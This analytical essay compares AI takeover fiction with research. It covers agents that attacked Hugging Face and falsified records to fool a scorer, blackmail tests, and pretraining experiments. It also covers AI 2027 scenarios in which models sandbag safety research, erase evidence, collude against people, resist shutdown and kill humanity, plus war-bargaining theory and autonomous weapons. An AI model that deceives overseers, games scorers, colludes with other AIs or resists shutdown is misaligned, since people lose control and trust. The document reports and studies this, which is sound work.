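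The case gives mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. Two thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help but hoped it would turn up something useful. The theory predicts this kind of resource seeking. Some agents also gave up their own runs for the group, carrying out experiments that would probably end their chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One that still had a large budget left was reluctant, then concluded that its own prospects were already close to nothing and wrote "Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the theory, which treats survival as an intermediate aim that an agent should give up when doing so serves its goal better. Skynet would never make such a sacrifice, and people who expect every dangerous AI to cling to existence would not have predicted it.

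The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records contain small tests of this. In every case that METR saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. That may be little comfort, since the same skill would work on people who relied on those records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader commented there that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This is very nearly a definition of instrumental convergence, though the comment was meant to sound less alarming than a story about rebellious machines.

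The agreed scope of the investigation excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may partly explain why they cooperated. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of a public model running without its usual filters against hacking. The investigators also relied heavily on the public model to read the records, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Nothing in the report indicates that the agents had aims beyond the test or wanted power over people. The incident is good evidence that an ordinary aim can lead AI agents to attack outsiders, but it provides very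 little evidence about lasting goals.

### Whether stories can supply the motive

The text that language models learn from includes *The Terminator*, AM's speeches and much discussion of both. Imitation could therefore be a fifth motive, because an AI might misbehave after learning that AIs misbehave. A story could then help bring about what it depicts, although Yudkowsky was right that it is not evidence about the future.

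The idea became news through a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors email at a fictional company and discovers that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers sometimes did too. At the time, Anthropic didn't know why.

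A year later, Anthropic had a partial answer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the test the model was working on its own with software tools. They think that, without training for this situation, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and relied on earlier expectations of how an AI would act, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. The press made the claim stronger. Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, omits both the training gap and the words "most likely". The company's publicity seems to have encouraged such readings. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company as primarily blaming internet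 text that portrays AI as evil.

The evidence for the weaker claim is suggestive. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as it would if it were playing a character. Misbehaviour also fell when the researchers trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in the largest such experiment, which combined stories with documents about the company's written principles for Claude.

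But the experiments added good stories without removing the bad ones, so they don't show how much harm the bad ones had done. Some training without fiction also worked at least as well. Training on examples in which the model merely declined to misbehave in similar tests reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the answers so that the model also explained its values brought it down to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user on an ethical problem, had the same effect.

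Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the missing experiment with four language models trained from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tiny by current standards. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks an AI that is designing its successor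 whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own.

The table gives the share of harmful choices before any safety training. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first group of questions, and the researchers wrote none for the second group.

| What the model read about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
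|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI therefore seems to affect how these models answer as an AI, and ordinary web text seems to make the answers worse. The effect of the extra bad examples seems weak, since it disappears on the questions they did not cover. The effect was much larger when the examples appeared only near the end of training. The rate then rose to between 67% and 74% on the first group of questions, and it also rose on the second.

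Further training to be helpful and harmless reduced these differences but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model that had read good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model that had read bad examples throughout its training now did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Models that had read the bad examples only late in training still did worse than the ordinary one, at 42–43%. The same documents could therefore hurt or help depending on when the model read them, and nobody can fully explain why yet.

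These experiments don't isolate the effect of fiction. The artificial documents included research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed sober writing about AI along with stories about killer robots. When the researchers tried improving a model with stories alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the results were poor. They suspect that too much of a story's text is about scenery and other characters. Anthropic's success with stories may come from its larger models or from stories written to match its principles, but no one has compared the two directly. Choosing between two answers in a quiz is also very different from taking action, and the cost of training kept the researchers from repeating each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

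Blackmail has almost vanished from Anthropic's own test, on which the company reports a perfect score for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5. Silicon Canals cites a footnote for the possibility that later models read about the test during training. If so, some of the improvement could come from recognising the test. Other failures have replaced blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Few novels are about an AI that mislabels data, so imitation of fiction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It doesn't obviously explain the Hugging Face agents either, whose notes are mostly about scorers and deadlines.

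An AI that copies a villain can do as much damage as one that reaches the same conclusion by itself, but developers can deal with copying more easily. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of AI behaving well, without removing anything, lowered it to 9%. This suggests that novelists can keep writing about machines like AM, as long as developers also give their models better examples to imitate.

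## Rival superintelligences: fight, bargain or merge

An AI that takes resources from people because they are useful has the same reason to take them from other AIs. In stories with several powerful machines, the machines usually merge, fight or divide the world among themselves. Which of these happens can matter to the human characters as much as the machines' goals, because the machines might need human allies during a war but not after making peace.

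### Merger, war and division in fiction

In *Colossus*, the defence computers of the two superpowers merge. Soon after the Americans give Colossus control of their nuclear weapons, they find out that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. Colossus asks for a connection to it, and both governments agree. The computers begin by exchanging simple mathematics and soon reach mathematics that nobody can follow. When the governments become alarmed and cut the link, the machines fire nuclear missiles to get it back, and afterwards they rule the world as one. Their goals are compatible from the start, because each machine's job is to prevent an attack on its own country, and a single machine in charge of both arsenals can do both jobs.

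By the time C. Robert Cargill's novel *Sea of Rust* (2017) begins, robots have killed every human on Earth. Giant mainframes known as One World Intelligences demand that each robot give up its separate mind and join them, and they hunt down those that refuse. Independent robots like the narrator, a scavenger called Brittle, are in the position that people have in other takeover stories. Two of the mainframes, CISSUS and VIRGIL, are also at war with each other. Their war is hard to settle because each wants to be the only mind in the world, and they can't share that position.

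Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) depict a society of AIs, the TechnoCore, which broke away from human control long ago but still supplies people with advice and technology. It has three main factions. The Stables want to go on living alongside people, the Volatiles want to get rid of them, and the Ultimates want to build a godlike Ultimate Intelligence and would sacrifice anyone for it, including other AIs. People have no say in this dispute, though their survival depends on it.

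David Pulver's role-playing game setting *Reign of Steel* (1997) has the most detailed treaty. In 2031 a supercomputer in Manila becomes self-aware, predicts that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years, and decides to speed this up so that it can survive. It awakens other supercomputers, and together they kill about two thirds of humanity, largely with engineered diseases, before starting an open war. By 2037 only about 40 million people are left, and the AIs disagree about whether to exterminate or enslave them. Rather than fight over it, they divide the Earth and nearby space into 18 zones, put one AI in charge of each, and ban the creation of more AIs.

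Like human governments, the AIs don't always keep their treaty. The AI in Tokyo secretly breaks the ban. After an experiment by the AI in Brisbane devastates New Zealand, the others agree on new restrictions, though some do so grudgingly. A few secretly help human resistance fighters to hurt a rival. So competition between machines protects people in this setting, but only after more than 99% of humanity has died.

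### The bargaining theory of war

Whether real machines would be more likely to behave like Colossus or like Cargill's mainframes depends on why rivals fight. War destroys things both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided. The political scientist James Fearon sought to explain why rivals fight anyway in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War", which set out the standard version of the bargaining theory of war.

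Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war would leave more deals that both sides prefer to it.

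Now suppose A wrongly believes it has a 90% chance of winning. It expects 80 from a war and refuses anything less, but B knows the true odds and won't give up more than 70. They fight, even though they could have made a deal. With these costs, A can overestimate its chances by up to 20 percentage points and there will still be a deal both sides would accept. B can try to correct A's mistake, but a weak B would also claim to be strong, so A has good reason not to believe it.

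A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds perfectly. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and the prize is long-lasting, like territory, so this year's share matters little compared with all the later ones. B would accept a 60–40 split if it were permanent. But next year A will expect 80 from a war and can demand at least that much, leaving B with 20 at most. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks today, even though it will probably lose and A would gladly have bound itself to the 60–40 split if it could. Waiting could still be better for B if A's chance were going to stay below 0.8, so the critical increase is again 20 points.

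Fearon considered a third possibility, that the prize can't be divided, but he found it less convincing because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Cargill's mainframes may be an exception, since it's hard to see what would compensate a machine for not being the only mind in existence. The theory also assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. Ellison's AM hates people, so hurting them is a benefit to it, and if that benefit exceeds both sides' combined losses from war, no bargaining range is left.

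### People against AI

The theory offers some hope that people and AIs with conflicting goals would make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that there is less hope than there seems, because people and AIs are unusually likely to misjudge the odds and to break promises to each other. He limits the argument to AIs that are roughly as powerful as people, since much weaker ones would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The arithmetic supports this limit. If 100 units are at stake, and an AI has a 0.99 probability of winning them but would lose 1 unit by fighting, war is worth 98 units to it. People could then hope for at most 2 units from a peaceful settlement, which might not be much better for them than losing a war.

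Mistakes about the odds are likely because there has never been a war between people and AI, and nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. AI systems also have unusual strengths and weaknesses. For example, biological weapons may not affect them, and they make decisions far faster than people do. Goldstein admits that this unpredictability won't necessarily make the two sides disagree about the odds, since they could be equally uncertain. But he expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people will be overconfident because they can't imagine AI as anything but a docile tool. Someone who is certain that humans would win will see no reason to negotiate.

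Power shifts are the more serious problem. AI systems keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may start to improve themselves. People who expect to be much weaker next year have a reason to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. The obvious compromises don't help much, because they also change who is stronger. For example, an AI that accepts an off switch loses the power to enforce the rest of the deal, and people lose that power if they let the AI improve itself.

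Fearon argued in later work that rational rivals may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually, so sudden shifts are the dangerous ones. If A's chance of winning rises by a couple of percentage points each year, B can make a small concession each time and may never find fighting worthwhile. B could still lose nearly everything without a war, much as people do in Butler's letter of 1863.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often stop at a river or a border, or refrain from using gas, because each expects the other to recognise the same line. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each therefore wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and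 not otherwise. But AIs may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the AIs sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities. This is perhaps the weakest part of the argument, because people and AIs could talk instead of guessing at each other's intentions, and AIs that had learned from human writing would understand limits such as borders.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and possibly a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Trade and property rights would give AIs more to lose from a war. Some of these proposals conflict. Property and territory make peace more valuable to AIs but also make them stronger, and AIs would have reason to resist a limit on their improvement. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways,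 so that they find it harder to act together. That would help only if different AIs do have trouble cooperating.

### Could AIs bind themselves to a deal?

Two competing AIs face the same problems, and power could shift between them even faster. If one has a lead of a few months while AI research is speeding up, the other can expect to fall further behind and has a reason to act at once. But AIs may be able to make their promises credible in ways that people can't.

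People can't read each other's minds, so they rely on contracts, hostages and reputation. An AI is a file that it could in principle show to its rival. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could help two programs cooperate in a game where each gains by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat. Each program can read the other's code before it moves, and its rule is "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise cheat". If both players use this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can do better by switching to another, because the other side would then cheat.

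Real AI systems are much harder to read. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can yet translate into goals. Rivals from different companies wouldn't be identical, so each would have to predict what the other would do in situations that had never come up. Even if an AI could read its rival's weights perfectly, the rival could hand over an honest copy and run a different one in a hidden data centre. The weights are also the most valuable thing an AI has. A rival that receives them can borrow its best ideas or search for weaknesses, so the inspection might itself cause the kind of power shift that ruins deals.

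*AI 2027* describes another method, in which the two AIs jointly design a new one that pursues a compromise between their goals, or that must always obey their treaty, and then let it replace them both. They would need to know how to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can do today. An appendix to the scenario argues that anyone who could make an AI follow a company's rules could also make it follow a treaty. The AIs would then have to complete the swap without either side cheating. If one side breaks the deal when the swap is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. It could hide some data centres, but the new AI would hunt for them.

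The example is less reassuring when the swap is only 3% complete, so the two sides would need some other reason to trust each other at the start. A bigger problem is that an AI that understands the successor's design much better can hide a flaw in it that the other won't find, and a weaker AI that knows this may refuse to take part. The method therefore seems to work best between near equals, unless checking a design turns out to be much easier than hiding a flaw in it.

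### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a race in which, by August 2027, OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has about 10%. DeepCent has kept up partly by stealing the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2. In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it wants to keep doing research and gaining knowledge and influence, and it cares about what people want roughly as much as most people care about what insects want.

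Agent-3 finds that its successor, Agent-4, gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing this research badly on purpose. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so in the race ending OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and continues.

The fixes don't work. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using it in November. The older AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or on its side. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, though hardly anyone notices at the time.

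The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, sees that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. Although their goals differ, the two secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each then warns its own country's military about the other country's terrifying new weapons. Both countries respond by giving AI more control over weapons and factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both will be replaced by Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The Americans ceremoniously replace the chips that run Agent-5, under international monitoring, and the Chinese do much the same.

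Consensus-1 really serves the goals of the two AIs and no longer has a rival. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It then spreads through the solar system and covers the Earth with laboratories and data centres to suit Agent-4. The Chinese AI's goals also affect the result, but the scenario leaves open exactly how much.

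By the standards of the bargaining theory this is a success, since two rivals avoid a ruinous war and keep their agreement. It is harder to explain why the agreement holds from 2028, when they secretly make it, until the swap in 2029. By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, whereas DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. If the gap is growing, DeepCent-2 should expect Agent-5 to break the deal. It has some leverage, because it could warn people about Agent-5 and China has weapons of its own, but *AI 2027* barely explains why that is enough.

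### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2, which it turns into Deep-1.

The American companies differ in how safe their AIs are. NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, although it knows the risk, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4% to 9% and gets better at detecting deception. Elaris uses this research to train Elara-3, which mostly shares its makers' aims. OpenBrain devotes 3% to safety and ends up with Agent-4.

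Agent-4 expects people to discover its aims and wants a way out. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, so it can let Chinese hackers steal its weights. Deep-1 has aims of its own and secretly contacts the stolen copy. The two then merge their operations, and hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout DeepCent. Neither can seize power alone, so both have a reason to stick to the arrangement. Agent-4's ideas improve Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

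A leaked memo about Agent-4 alarms the United States. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its records, and it makes Elara-3 look suspicious too, so the human experts can't be sure which to believe. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway and later moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

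By then Agent-4 has copied itself to data centres around the world. In November it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate everyone else. The United States offers a share of its compute to countries that accept inspections, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, and Agent-4 helps terrorists make viruses. The two AIs still put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and they expect to lose their advantage as Elara-3 improves. They therefore try to bring about a war soon, as the theory predicts for the declining side in a power shift.

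An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre in December nearly gives them one, but the United States limits its retaliation. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly and propose a settlement in which Elara-3 gets the Earth and the three divide the rest of the universe.

| AI | Whose aims it serves | Main backers | Share of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | Its own | China | 50% |
| Agent-4 | Its own | More than a dozen governments | 25% |
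| Elara-3 | Mostly its makers' | The United States and its allies | 25% |

Elara-3 reports all this to the White House, which accepts. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their own backers only about the public part of the deal, an arms control treaty for AI.

A quarter seems very little for the stronger side. If the other two AIs have a 10% chance of winning, a war is worth 90% of what is at stake to people before counting losses, so they should accept 25% only if they expect losses equivalent to at least 65%. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 regards the deaths as a terrible loss and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to a gamble. Agent-4 and Deep-2 fear destruction less and don't care much about the Earth. The side that minds a war less tends to get more in bargaining, which puts people at a disadvantage if their opponents are machines.

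The deal also has to stop the power shift, because otherwise Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to ignore the deal. At first the methods are very crude. Governments shut down about 90% of AI compute, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, and use mass surveillance to look for hidden data centres and biological weapons. Meanwhile, the AIs design their own Consensus-1 to enforce both the public treaty and the secret division of space. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else, and by the end of 2028 it is on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs are fairly sure it has the goals they intended, and it keeps the bargain over the following decades. The Chinese government learns too late that Deep-2 betrayed it, and falls, while people permanently lose three quarters of space.

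Whether this counts as a takeover is debatable. People keep the Earth, and one government knowingly agreed to the terms, but the rest of the world had no say and nobody can reverse the decision. The ending is only one possibility. The scenario's author chose it largely because a deal that holds is easier to model than a world war. The author is also more optimistic about making AI safe than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he adds that similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. The author tried endings without a joint successor or with a different treaty, ran into problems, and finished surprisingly close to the safer ending of *AI 2027*. Perhaps a joint successor is the natural solution, but the author admits taking the idea from *AI 2027* and allows that a lack of imagination may explain the resemblance.

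### Would rivals keep each other in check?

When more companies build powerful AI, there is a better chance that at least one gets safety right, but also a greater chance that at least one fails. Some people find having several companies reassuring because their AIs might restrain each other, as rival states sometimes do. If each of three companies has an independent 30% chance of getting safety right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%. The world would then almost certainly have a dangerous AI, and would depend on the safe ones, if there were any, to stop it.

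The three-company scenario describes advantages on both sides of a contest between a safe AI and a dangerous one. A safe AI can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to defend in the long run than a lie, and it can expect people to give it compute and other help. A dangerous AI can break laws and act without permission. It can also choose where to fight, so if attack is easier than defence in even one important area, such as biological weapons, it can concentrate there.

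Rival AIs could protect people even if none of them shared human aims, but three conditions would have to be met. First, the AIs would have to be close enough in strength that none could simply win, and so far the real race has been fairly close. Second, one AI would have to see through another's plans. Both scenarios make this plausible, since an AI can recognise a plot that it would carry out itself. Third, that AI would have to gain more by warning people than by joining the plot. This condition seems the least likely to be met, because an AI with something to hide can't safely draw attention to its rival. People might examine both AIs and shut them down.

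The bargaining theory makes joining the plot look attractive. Rivals who know the odds and can keep their promises should usually be able to avoid a war, but they may do so by taking from someone else. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria eased the tension among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland.

People could try to break up an alliance between two AIs by offering one of them a better deal. Suppose people and two AIs are competing for a prize of 100, and any two of them can beat the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. People can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40, but the AI that is left out can offer people 50 to change sides again. No agreement is safe from a better offer unless two parties can bind themselves to it. If AIs can bind themselves by creating a joint successor, while people can neither verify an AI's promises nor guarantee their own beyond the next election,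 people will probably be left out.

While humans still control the hardware, they have some ways to prevent AIs from colluding. In the safer ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so the copies have to write to each other in English, which weaker AIs can check for lies. Researchers also isolate older copies and ask each the same questions, as police do with suspects.

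Evidence from real systems is suggestive but doesn't settle much. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the models soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Hundreds of agents also cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they had little rivalry to overcome. A more informative experiment would give models from different companies conflicting goals, let each choose between reporting the other to a human and sharing some gain with it, and vary the reward for reporting. Outside an experiment, an AI that informed on a rival would also have to trust people to deliver the reward, and people have had very little practice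 at keeping promises to AIs.

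## Autonomous attack machines

Wars in fiction about AI are usually fought with machines that pick their own victims. An attack machine, legally termed an autonomous weapon, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. It doesn't have to be clever, look like a person or want anything, and a few weapons have met this definition for more than 40 years.

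### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so many discussions start with the American one. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after someone has activated it, with no more input from its operator. "Engage" here means attack. Under this definition, a drone that flies itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses its targets.

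| System | Who selects the target | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Not autonomous |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle the pilot has marked | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself while an operator watches | The weapon | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of tank and attacks it | The weapon | Autonomous, needs senior review |
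| Software that recommends targets to an officer | The officer | Not autonomous, if the officer really decides |

Automatic defences count as autonomous even though an operator can stop them. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a person would be too slow. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts such defences from an extra review if they target objects rather than people. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this in urgent cases. The United States therefore allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each shot, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording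 leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what is appropriate.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or to software that attacks computers. OpenAI's agents chose to break into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but they wouldn't have counted as autonomous weapons under it even if an army had been running them.

A drone that a person aims but that guides itself over the last stretch is a borderline case. Suppose the pilot marks a truck on his screen from a kilometre away. Jamming then cuts the radio link, but the drone keeps the truck in view and hits it. This is semi-autonomous, because a person selected that truck. If the pilot had instead sent the drone to a village to hit any truck of that model, it would be an autonomous weapon, because under the directive, choosing a type of vehicle doesn't count as selecting a target. The two drones may differ only in a software setting,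 so investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage which kind it was. A drone can also select a target by accident, for example if the marked truck drives behind a barn and the drone follows a different truck out the other side.

These definitions may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it, so this section uses the January 2023 definitions.

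In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should go further and explicitly include the software that directs weapons in the definition. If a program combines the sensor reports, picks the targets and sends out the drones, the program is making the decision, and the drones may be no more autonomous than artillery shells. This seems right, and it matters for takeover because an AI that controlled such a program would not need to control each weapon separately.

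### Where fiction puts the danger

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", the weapons are small bladed robots called claws. Their automatic factories have started producing models that look human, including a wounded soldier and a boy with a teddy bear, because soldiers let such figures into their bunkers. Major Hendricks, an American officer, tries to find out what one unidentified model, the second variety, looks like. He discovers that it is the woman he has just helped leave for the secret human base on the Moon. His only consolation is that she carried a bomb designed to destroy other models, so the machines are already preparing to fight one another.

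The danger in Dick's story comes from weapons that improve themselves, which no real weapon does. Engineers in Ukraine redesign drones every few weeks, and AI may do more and more of that work, but people still decide what to build. The story justifies its humanlike robots better than most films do. The robots look like people in order to deceive them, which is one of the few good military reasons for giving a robot a human shape.

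Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) has much simpler machines. The crew of a powerful starship land on a distant planet to look for a lost ship, and find clouds of tiny metal insects descended from robots that an alien expedition left behind millions of years earlier. The robots competed for energy and fought each other, and small, simple ones survived. A single insect is harmless, but a cloud of them can produce magnetic fields that erase a person's memory or disrupt a computer. When the crew send out their most powerful fighting vehicle, the swarm scrambles its electronic brain and it becomes a threat to the crew, who eventually leave the planet.

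Nothing on Lem's planet has a plan or wants to conquer anyone. The bargaining theory of war doesn't apply, because the swarm can't make an offer or understand a threat. Lem also shows that a more intelligent opponent isn't necessarily more dangerous. But his insects evolved over millions of years and run on sunlight, whereas real drones run on short-lived batteries that people have to replace.

In the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), a salesman demonstrates a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers soon use such drones to kill senators, and then students who have shared a political video. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made the film with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Daniel Suarez's novel *Kill Decision* (2012) is also about killer drones, which coordinate like weaver ants and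 which nobody can trace. In both works the weapons do what the people who sent them want. The danger is that killing a thousand chosen people becomes cheap and the killers may get away with it.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, objected soon after the film's release that defences would develop too, and that chicken wire could stop a drone this small. Both sides in Ukraine have since hung nets over roads, which supports his point. But it is much easier to protect a road or a parliament with nets than to protect everyone who has shared a video.

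In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos takes control of cars, lifts and domestic robots and makes them attack their owners. Wilson has a doctorate in robotics, and the remote hijacking he describes is quite realistic. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, that would let one hijacked robot take over others within Bluetooth range. The novel is less realistic in assuming that household machines would make good soldiers. A car can kill people, but few homes have a robot more capable than a vacuum cleaner, which could do little harm.

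Of these five works, only *Robopocalypse* has a plot that depends on an AI that wants power. The other plots depend on a design process that people no longer control, the passage of a very long time, or a customer who has enemies, and such customers already exist.

### Autonomy in current wars

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, but people still make most of the decisions. A typical mission needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to approve the attack. Hitting one target with one small drone therefore takes three to six people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so the shortage of crews is a strong reason to automate. Jamming is another, since a drone that loses its radio link will usually crash or drift off course unless it can navigate by itself.

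Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is now routine in Ukraine, but full autonomy is harder to establish. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later in the same analysis, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first claim may use a much stricter standard. A drone that follows a route planned by a person but chooses its own target on arrival would not meet that standard, yet it would still be an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Public information doesn't always show how much a person was involved in a particular attack, so outsiders often can't check.

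On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia, and damaged or destroyed bombers at several air bases. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own human operator. The attack used cheap weapons and came as a surprise, as in *Kill Decision*, but Ukraine claimed responsibility the same day, whereas the novel's attackers are anonymous.

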